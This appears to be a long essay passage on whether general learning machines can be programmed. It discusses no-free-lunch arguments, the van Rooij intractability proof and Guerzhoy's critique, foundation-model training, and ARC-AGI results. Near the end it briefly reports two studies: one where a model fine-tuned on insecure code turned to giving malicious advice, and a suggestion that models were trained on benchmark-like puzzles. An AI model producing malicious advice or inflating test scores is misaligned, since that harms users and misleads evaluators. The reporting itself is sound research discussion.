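Simple data are extremely rare among all possible data. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of 100 bits come from a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Suppose a learner perfectly predicted the unseen bits of every such string. For its overall average to be 50%, as the theorem requires, its accuracy on the other strings would only have to be about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point below 50%. No real learner could predict the simple strings perfectly, because the bits it has seen often fit several patterns. But a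 learner can evidently do much better than guessing on patterned data while doing almost no worse than guessing on the rest.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data are simple in this sense. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with an ordinary compression program. Text made of randomly chosen symbols would have less than a 1 in 10^1,292,913,987 chance of compressing this far. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed file was more than twice as large, so most of the reduction in size came from patterns in the text. Shuffling made less difference to recorded speech, which compressed to 8.4 gigabytes in its original order and 9.7 when shuffled.

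They then tested whether a bias designed for one field is useful in others. Convolutional networks are neural networks designed for pictures, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers gave such a network tables of data on topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures had no special relationship. The network still learned to predict well on new rows, and the researchers could explain most of its success mathematically by its preference for simple solutions. The assumption about neighbouring pixels was therefore a preference that the data could override.

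Language models also assign higher probabilities to simple patterns. The researchers measured the probability GPT-3 gave to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, roughly as it does in Solomonoff induction, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model.

They claim that this preference exists even before training, but the evidence is weak. They used GPT-2, an older model, in several sizes to generate 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols each, and scored every sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Random sequences averaged 98.36, and untrained models averaged about 98.0. That difference is too consistent to be chance but far too small to be much use. Trained models averaged between 46 and 61, so at least on this measure, most of the preference came from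 the training data.

This helps the case for a programmable general learner, because the programmer doesn't have to write most of the bias. But the bias then depends on what people have written, and it may not suit problems unlike any in the text.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested the belief that each problem needs its own learner. People usually choose a small network if they have few training images and a large one if they have many. The researchers instead averaged the outputs of a small network and a large one, with a penalty that favoured the small network unless the large one clearly fitted the data better.

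| Image collection | Small network | Large network | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small) | 93.8% | 72.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small) | 75.2% | 48.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet (large) | 69.8% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and did about three percentage points worse on the third. With a different large network, it did slightly better than the small network on the third. All three collections contain photographs, so the result is more about the amount of data than the variety of tasks.

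They also calculate that automatic selection could choose among many more methods. If someone tested 100 million learning methods on 20,000 held-back examples and kept the best, its measured error rate would be within 3.4 percentage points of the true one, with more than 99% confidence. This assumes that later examples come from the same source as the held-back ones, which is a big assumption for a machine that keeps encountering new kinds of problem.

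Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorem should play no part in debates about whether machine learning can be automated. They acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically that all real data are simple, and they describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept. Selection is also a problem, because people compile data sets about things they expect to be predictable, and a survey of these might make the world look simpler than it is. Still, a self-improving system would mostly need to learn about programs, computers and physical processes, which have plenty of structure that people already use.

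### General or universal?

Chollet takes a more careful position in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He still cites the theorem, but notes that the problems that matter in our universe are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems. He now treats generality as a matter of degree, because a system's scope of application may be wide or narrow. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills within that scope.

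He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved largely for life on the African savanna, yet they can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. Their generality is limited, though, and they are useless on the surface of Venus or in interstellar space. He argues that the mind is general in the same limited sense. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of cities, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining city. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, struggle in three, and can hardly do them in four.

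Chollet thinks inborn assumptions make general learning possible. Following a theory from developmental psychology, he lists four kinds: that the world contains objects that persist, that some of these objects pursue goals, basic ideas of number, and basic ideas of geometry. A child who had to discover all this from scratch would learn much more slowly. But he thinks it makes no sense to aim for absolutely general intelligence, and that designers must start from a target scope. They can describe that scope as "what humans can learn" rather than as a list of tasks, and he sees no reason why machines couldn't go beyond it.

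The argument became public again in December 2025, when Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Fast Company (2025) reports that he said people seem general to themselves because they can't imagine the many problems they are unable to grasp. One of his examples was chess, which he said people are terrible at because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

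Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accepted the no-free-lunch theorem's implication that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he said the architecture of brains and foundation models is in principle "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

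LeCun and three colleagues answered at length in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They take Hassabis to mean by general intelligence the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that people have neither, because their finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

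Hassabis's claim is too strong if "learning" means finding a pattern from data alone. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any program that somebody explained to them, much as Turing's universal machine can. But finding a program from data is a different task, and Putnam proved that no computable learner can find every computable pattern. If brains are approximately Turing machines, as Hassabis says, the proof applies to them too.

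The reply by Goldfeder and colleagues has a different weakness. People can indeed learn only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but nearly all of the rest have no pattern to learn. With 20 yes-or-no facts about a message, there are 2^1,048,576 ways to sort the possible messages into spam and good mail. For almost all of these, no description is much shorter than a list of about a million answers. A learner could get those answers right without seeing them only if they were built in. Chollet's examples are better evidence of human specialisation, because finding a long route is an orderly problem that a short program handles better than people do.

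Chess is a less convincing example, because it shows that people play badly compared with machines, but not that chess is outside their scope. Goldfeder and colleagues say it isn't hard to write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best human player ever. People wrote those programs, which suggests that a person with a computer has a much wider scope than a person without one. Chollet accepts that tools and cooperation make people more general, but he doesn't think they make anyone universal.

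Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will always beat it. This is a good objection to a machine that must master every task in advance, but a learner only needs to use energy on the tasks it meets, and what it learns from one often helps with the next. A specialist may well beat a generalist with the same resources, but the generalist could still be good enough, or learn to build the specialist.

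The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hassabis accepts that real systems specialise, and LeCun and his co-authors want to build a machine that can learn to surpass people at "anything important that we can do" and also acquire useful skills that people lack. They recommend that it use unlabelled data to learn a broad model of how the world works. Its scope would be extremely wide, and nobody would have to list the tasks. Neither position supports the conclusion that such a learner can't be programmed.

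An older forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, dismisses the no-free-lunch theorems for a similar reason, since a useful intelligence needs to do well in most environments, not all of them. But the post also raises the possibility that a stronger theorem might make it very hard for any system to generalise widely. Such a theorem would have to cover the patterned problems that people want to solve. It would probably also have to count the learner's computing time, which Wolpert's theorem leaves out.

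## Has learning a general intelligence from data been proved intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem that takes computing time into account and applies it to learning to behave as people do, a problem full of patterns. The paper claims to "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". If the proof is right, someone could write the learning program, but no one could run it long enough to produce anything like a mind.

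They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, which Roli and colleagues deny. So they agree that a program could behave like a person, and argue only that nobody can feasibly find such a program by training on examples of what people do.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n². For an input of size 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while a method that needs 2^n steps would take 2^100, as many as in the example where Levin search takes 40,000 years.

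Suppose a host has 100 possible guests and a long list of conditions, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". Checking whether a proposed guest list meets them all is easy. But there are 2^100 possible guest lists, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid one for every set of conditions. This is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. SAT is also NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would provide fast methods for every problem in NP.

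Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Proving that a problem is NP-hard therefore shows that it is intractable only if P ≠ NP.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than real engineers do. Ingenia's data contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Ingenia can use any method of machine learning, including methods nobody has invented yet. The problem they set this engineer, AI-by-Learning, goes as follows:

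- A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour b is a string of m bits.
- In each situation, some set of behaviours B_s counts as human-like, out of the set B of all possible behaviours.
- Ingenia can draw samples (s, b) from a distribution D, which describes how often situations arise and what people do in them.
- The task is to find a program A, no longer than K bits, whose behaviour in a random situation is human-like with probability at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).
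- Ingenia's method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance level. If two of eight behaviours are human-like, a program that chooses at random is right 25% of the time. The margins ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If n = 100 and both margins are 1/n², the program needs to be right only 25.01% of the time, and the method can fail to find such a program in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts.

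The limit K represents the memory available for the finished program. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that every candidate program is fast, so any difficulty comes from finding the right one rather than from running it.

### The proof

The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which does not involve people. You can sample n-bit questions, each with a one-bit answer, and you know that either some fast program of at most k bits answers every question correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, even with unlimited time. You have to determine which is true.

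The two cases look easy to tell apart, but Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, settling a question that had been open for about three decades. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its questions as situations and its answers as behaviours, set K to k, and run M on the samples.
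3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the program that does best.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly find a program that beats chance in one of its runs. If none exists, no program M produces can beat chance, because M's programs are subject to the same length limit. So the four steps would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Assuming that is impossible, M can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

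"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes from its intractability proof that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like a single human capacity such as language or reasoning. It calls current systems "decoys" that seem human-like because people test them badly, and argues that rigorous tests would show that they are wrong in exponentially many situations. It also argues that engineers couldn't avoid this problem by modelling one capacity at a time, because if they could also fit the pieces together quickly, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the proof rules out.

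They also argue that nobody can justifiably call human-level AI inevitable without a method that provably finds it in a reasonable time. This is a good point, but it doesn't depend on the theorem, because calling something inevitable without proof that it will happen is already an overstatement. Their claim that human-level AI almost certainly won't happen soon does depend on the theorem.

### Whose behaviour?

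Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the meaning of D changes partway through the argument. D at first describes what people do in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time, which means any data that some fast program can generate.

The change happens in step 2, where the proof runs M, which is supposed to be a method for learning human behaviour, on data from an arbitrary case of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learns how people play chess might work because human moves follow the rules of chess and a few familiar plans. It could still learn how people play chess even if it failed on the Perfect-vs-Chance data, so that failure would not produce a contradiction.

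Requiring M to work on all such data can repair the logic. Guerzhoy finds this requirement in the paper's appendix, where M must learn "regardless of the distribution". He accepts that the proof can then work, but the theorem is then about a method that learns every pattern of a certain kind, and human behaviour is only one of them. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples.

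To show how much the proof leaves out, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics stays the same, so the same reasoning would prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, which machines learned to do in 2012. In his even simpler example, the proof would make it intractable to learn to distinguish images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones.

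The restriction to data that a fast program can generate excludes very little, although Guerzhoy reads the paper, and a post by van Rooij on X, as suggesting that it is significant. A fast program can generate strings that no person would produce, or pair each question with its cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it.

Van Rooij has at least once stated the theorem more cautiously. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language studies, reports a talk in which van Rooij said that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Unlike the paper's abstract, that wording leaves open the possibility that a learner with the right assumptions could succeed.

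### A bar that is too low

Van Rooij and colleagues require performance only slightly better than chance, because proving that an easy task is intractable is a stronger result than proving that a difficult one is. This requirement is sensible for arbitrary data, but it makes the claim hard to believe for human behaviour, some of which is very easy to predict slightly better than chance.

Suppose a situation is a passage of English, the behaviour is the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000, and 100 of those words would be natural in any given place. A random choice is natural 0.2% of the time. Since roughly one word in twenty is "the", a program that always answers "the" is natural at least 5% of the time, however long the passages are. Nobody would call this one-line program intelligent, but it easily meets the standard that the theorem supposedly proves intractable.

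Being human-like should mean much more than this, but the theorem would then require a different definition, which someone would still have to supply.

### The limit on program length

The limit K also matters more than it seems to. Hirahara's "perfect" cases use parity rules, in which the answer is 1 if an odd number of certain bits in the question are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 100 → 1. The first bit must count, because 100 gives 1. The second bit then can't count, because 110 also gives 1, so the third must, because 011 gives 1. The answer to 101 is therefore 0, since both of the bits that count are 1.

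This is Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, which is fast even with thousands of bits. Hirahara points out that it easily finds a rule that fits the data in his problem. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a rule that fits can be compressed into a very short program. If the bits that count are all the even-numbered ones, for example, a short program can describe them, but an irregular selection may need a full list.

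A list of which bits count never needs more than n bits, so an engineer facing one of these supposedly hopeless data sets could solve it by buying a little more memory. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that Ingenia can buy memory, but they treat this as moving to a new case of the problem with a larger K. This is mathematically valid, since there are harder data sets for every K, but it is a strange model of engineering because engineers rarely care whether their program is the shortest possible.

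It would be more relevant to prove that learning is NP-hard even when the learner can use any fast program, regardless of its length. According to Hirahara, a large family of standard proof methods can't establish this unless a widely held belief about complexity is false. Researchers can prove that this kind of learning is hard if they assume that certain codes are unbreakable, but these proofs again concern data designed to be difficult.

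### What a proof about people would need

Guerzhoy argues that anyone who wants to repair the theorem faces serious barriers. He says he hasn't proved the opposite, that machines can learn human-level intelligence from data.

One obstacle to a proof is that "human-like" has no mathematical definition. To show that human behaviour is hard to learn, one would have to specify its distribution exactly, or at least the properties that make it hard to learn. Calling the distribution "almost arbitrary" is not enough, because sentences have grammar, photographs have edges and surfaces, and chess players mostly make legal moves. Proving that human behaviour is almost arbitrary in some interesting sense would itself be a remarkable discovery.

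Another approach would be to look for a part of human behaviour that nobody can learn to predict. People can follow algorithms, for instance, and some algorithms produce output that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it was made. If people can follow any algorithm, some of their behaviour might be impossible to learn from examples.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since working memory is small. They can do more with pen and paper, but then they write down intermediate steps, and seeing those steps may make the learner's task much easier. For example, long multiplication is harder to learn from questions and answers alone than from worked solutions. If the data leave out the steps, the problem may become unnatural. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but that hardly counts against a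 theory of intelligence. People may also mostly follow algorithms that have already been written down, in which case the learner could find the code in its training data.

A repaired proof would probably also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions a learner starts with. A learner with suitable assumptions can succeed where a blind search might take impractically long, as convolutional networks did with photographs. Guerzhoy grants that nobody may ever find the right assumptions for general intelligence, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that they can't be found.

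He also rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data and free choice of method make Ingenia's problem easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with arbitrary data makes it harder. Van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that the first effect outweighs the second.

Guerzhoy has since published his criticism in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) again describes the result as a proof that some functions are unlearnable, which is a different claim from the advertised one. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published reply from van Rooij and colleagues and no repaired proof.

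The 2026 paper also contains a weaker argument. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. Guerzhoy says that if producing such people is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and he would sooner doubt P ≠ NP. A simpler explanation is that producing them was never intractable, since an NP-hard problem has easy cases and this may have been one. Ingenia has to work from a record of human behaviour and evolution did not, so the existence of people doesn't directly refute the theorem. It does show that at least one process has made a human mind without solving every case of an NP-hard problem.

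### Hard in general, easy in practice

A worst-case result concerns the hardest inputs a method could meet. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that such a result doesn't show how common those inputs are, even if P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy uses SAT as an example. If each of the host's conditions mentions at most two guests, the problem becomes easy. Suppose the host tentatively invites Ann. Any condition mentioning Ann that this doesn't satisfy forces a decision about one other guest, which may force another, and so on. If the chain leads to a contradiction, the host tries leaving Ann out. If that fails too, no guest list works. If either choice succeeds, the host keeps those decisions and moves on to another undecided guest. With 100 guests, this takes at most 200 attempts.

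When a condition involves three guests, deciding about one may still leave a choice between the other two, and the choices can multiply. So SAT is NP-hard, but not every SAT problem is hard. Similarly, a proof that learning from arbitrary data is NP-hard doesn't show whether learning from human data is hard or easy.

Protein folding is a more striking example because it involves learning itself. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard in standard mathematical models. Yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which learned from known proteins, predicts many natural shapes accurately. The forum post *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* explains that natural proteins are a small, highly regular subset of all possible chains and bear almost no resemblance to the cases that make the general problem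 hard. Evolution tends to favor proteins that fold reliably. There is no reason to expect AlphaFold to work on a chain designed to defeat it, but biologists rarely need to predict the shape of such a chain.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, another forum post, goes further and claims that complexity theory tells us nothing practical about the limits of AI or human abilities. That is too strong, because cryptography, including the kind that protects online banking, depends on problems that seem to be hard in nearly every case, not just the worst one. A network trained only on examples probably couldn't learn to read well-encrypted messages, however much data it had.

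Hirahara and Nanashima, in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, describe the standard theory of learning as having two worst-case requirements, that the learner cope with every function in some class and with every distribution of examples. If "able to learn anything" means meeting both requirements for everything a fast program can compute, then no fast learner can do it, provided that modern ciphers are secure. The obstacle here is only time, whereas Putnam's proof ruled out learning every computable pattern even with unlimited time. But as with Putnam's sequences, a machine could fail to learn a good cipher from its output and still go on improving itself.

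## What do foundation models show about programming without a list of tasks?

The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues leaves open whether a machine can feasibly learn from ordinary human data, and companies have been trying this at large scale for years. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks nobody listed when training began. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models are the best available test of step 3, the claim that programming a system means specifying beforehand what it does across its whole range.

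### What people write and what training produces

The makers of a language model write or choose four things before training:

- **Data.** GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most came from filtered web pages, and the rest from books and Wikipedia.
- **Architecture.** This is the arrangement of the network's calculations. Nearly all language models use some version of the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. It takes a sequence of tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random.
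- **Loss.** This is a formula for how badly the model predicts.
- **Optimiser.** This is a procedure that works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the loss, and then moves all the weights a little in the better direction.

The loss for a text of N tokens is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over every position. It is the average prediction error in bits, the same measure that applied to Solomonoff's method. Nobody has to label anything, as the users of the spam filter did, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position.

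Training on this loss is called pretraining, since other kinds of training usually follow. The instructions for it are short. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a bare-bones open-source implementation, uses about 600 lines of code for the model and the training loop, with no instructions for translation, arithmetic or law. The optimiser set all 175 billion of GPT-3's weights.

### How one formula leads to many abilities

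Suppose a web page contains the line "3,417 + 2,806 = 6,223". A model that can't add might give all ten digits equal probability, for a loss of 3.3 bits on each digit of the answer, or about 13 bits in all. A model that can add would have almost no loss on those digits. If sums are common enough in the data, the optimiser can lower the loss by moving the weights towards a network that adds. Similarly, the ability to translate helps predict a French sentence printed below its English original, and the ability to play chess helps predict the next move in the record of a game. The text is so varied that no single method predicts much of it, so the loss falls furthest if the network acquires many different abilities.

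But an ability lowers the average loss only to the extent that the text requires it, and the optimiser may find a simpler approximation instead. With some solved examples in its input, GPT-3 got all two-digit additions right, about 80% of three-digit ones and only 25% of four-digit ones. It almost never managed to spell a word backwards. Few texts require that, and since a token usually covers several letters, GPT-3 didn't receive the letters individually. The spam filter that couldn't recognise "l0ttery" had a similar limitation, and both limitations resulted from choices the programmers had made.

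### Picking up a task from the input

GPT-3 attracted attention mainly for in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from its input without any change to its weights. If the input lists "plum: P4", "cherry: C6" and "fig: F3", followed by "apricot:", a current model will normally continue with "A7", the word's first letter and length. This code is probably new, and nobody trained the model on it as a task.

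Nobody programmed in-context learning either. Ordinary text is full of local conventions, such as the layout of a price list or the abbreviations in a glossary. A model that picks up the convention from the first few lines predicts the rest better, so pretraining favours networks that learn while they read. GPT-3 got 34% of three-digit additions right when the input contained only the question, and about 80% when it also contained solved examples. Running OpenAI's training program, which is itself a learner, had produced a second learner that OpenAI hadn't designed.

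How much models learn this way is open to dispute. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave twelve models, including GPT-3, examples of classification tasks with randomly chosen labels. The models did almost as well as with correct labels, so for those tasks the examples mostly indicated which familiar task the user wanted. The fruit code can't be solved by choosing a familiar task, though one could still call it a new combination of two familiar tasks, spelling and counting. In-context learning also doesn't change the model's weights, so the code is lost by the next conversation unless another program saves it.

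### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, generalised from decades of such results. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had each tried to build their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while and then held them back. In every case, the methods that eventually worked best were search and learning, which are general and kept improving as computers got faster. Sutton concluded that people should build in only the methods for finding and capturing complexity, not what they themselves have discovered.

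The history of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that Chollet published with his 2019 paper on intelligence, fits this well. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that 913 teams entered the first public contest in 2020. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, and that approach dominated for another three years. By November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5% on hidden puzzles of the same kind, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of verified scores.

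Pretraining alone didn't achieve this. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that models which answer without first working through the problem still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had to add a further kind of training to make them, and the sceptics' second objection is about that training.

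### Did humanity write the list?

Their first objection is that the list of tasks does exist, but the programmers didn't write it. The web contains textbooks with worked answers, translated treaties, repair manuals and forums where people explain how to fix a tap. Millions of people wrote down what to do in millions of situations, and engineers copied this into the training data. If a model's abilities come from this material, step 3 still holds, with humanity as the programmer. Sutton has similar doubts. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation, as his essay recommends, but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge.

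Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that the diversity of the training data ultimately limits how general a model can become, whatever its design. Any finite dataset is incomplete, because there is no end to the facts about the world, and it goes out of date. They imagine a virtual assistant that can do anything a person can do on a computer. If its makers train it only once, on a fixed set of conversations, it soon falls behind the news, the products on sale and eventually the language itself. Someone or something has to keep deciding which data to collect next, and pretraining doesn't include that decision.

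GPT-3 got about 80% of 2,000 three-digit additions right, although Brown and colleagues found only 17 of them in its training text. Copying could therefore account for only about 1% of the answers. Many of the model's mistakes were the kind a schoolchild makes, such as failing to carry a 1. It had evidently learned something like a rule from examples of other sums. In Deutsch's comparison between a list of temperatures and the formula that converts them, this rule corresponds to the formula, but no programmer supplied it.

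The text used to train a foundation model is not a specification either. The people who wrote the recipes and repair manuals in it were not describing how a program should behave, and an engineer could not use it as such a description, because it also contains wrong sums, spam and contradictions. It is closer to what a child gets from growing up among people who talk and write. A child's abilities also depend heavily on those people, but few would say that they programmed the child.

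The objection is stronger as a claim about scope. A model can learn a rule that many examples share, but it has little information about things no one has written about, such as the sound a particular machine makes just before it breaks down.

### Practice grounds built one subject at a time

The further training that produced o1 and its successors works roughly as follows. Engineers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check. The model writes many attempts, the program (the checker) marks them, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make reasoning like that in the successful attempts more likely. The checker might compare the final number with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or run code against a set of tests. Engineers call a set of problems with its tools and checker an environment, and good ones are expensive to build.

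*ARC-AGI-3* argues that this sets a clear limit on what such models can do. They can automate a field if the underlying model already knows enough about it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Otherwise, the paper claims, they still depend on training for specific tasks, though they now learn specific chains of reasoning instead of specific answers. If so, companies extend the scope of their models by paying for environments in one field after another, starting where the returns are highest. Lenat similarly prepared EURISKO by hand for Traveller, on a far smaller budget.

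These models' progress in mathematics fits that account. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that about five years earlier, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of primary-school word problems, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In 2023 the company's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and by Mint's account an unreleased model has since solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems and several hundred other open questions. The column attributes this progress to companies using mathematics to train their models, and to mathematical answers being right or wrong, which lets a model learn from its mistakes.

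The paper overstates the contrast between this and human reasoning, which it says isn't bound by knowledge of a field. A good lawyer with no training in chemistry reasons poorly about chemistry. But people do get started in an unfamiliar field without anyone first building them a practice environment, and the paper is right that a test should measure this ability.

Whether practice in one field helps in others depends partly on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than twenty openly available models that had been trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little in other fields. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. The model also improved in other fields when it learned by trial and error with a checker grading its answers, but it often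 lost general abilities when it learned to imitate written solutions. These results support the sceptics on many existing models, but they also show that training can improve abilities that the practice problems don't cover.

Training can also generalize in ways that nobody wants. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, though no one had listed this as a task. It did so about 20% of the time on a selection of questions.

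A model can score highly on a test without being able to transfer its skill to other tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that companies have, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. A model can invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. As evidence, the paper quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's colour codes, although the testers had given the model only grids of numbers and had not mentioned ARC.

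A program can build practice environments so that people don't have to build each one by hand. Jiang explains in his thesis that random variation isn't enough, because very few of the many possible environments are useful to a particular learner at a particular moment. His methods look for environments in which the learner does much worse than it could. One method starts with simple mazes or terrain, makes small edits, and keeps the versions where this gap is large, so the difficulty rises with the learner's skill. The programmer no longer has to list the environments but still supplies the walls and slopes they are made of, and the approach could lead to wide learning only if those materials are rich enough.

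### A game without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to test how a system copes with tasks nobody has prepared it for. The test consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them secret. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has up to seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

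*ARC-AGI-3* explains how the designers tried to keep the games unfamiliar and fair. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. These are close to the inborn assumptions on Chollet's list. The designers judged two games to be probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also required that random button-pressing complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

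The score depends on how many actions a player needs when playing a game for the first time, and later levels count for more. If a typical successful person completes a level in 20 actions and a model takes 40, the model scores (20/40)², or 25%, for that level. At 200 actions it would score 1%. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error scores close to zero even if it eventually succeeds.

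The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that ten members of the public tried each game and at least two of them completed every level. A typical person wouldn't necessarily complete every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

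The best models improved faster than almost any earlier test would have suggested:

| Month in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and covers only one of the model's settings, because the testers lacked time to try others. The two September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In its better configuration, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people, even once they could solve the games. By mid-November, it also listed models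 from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

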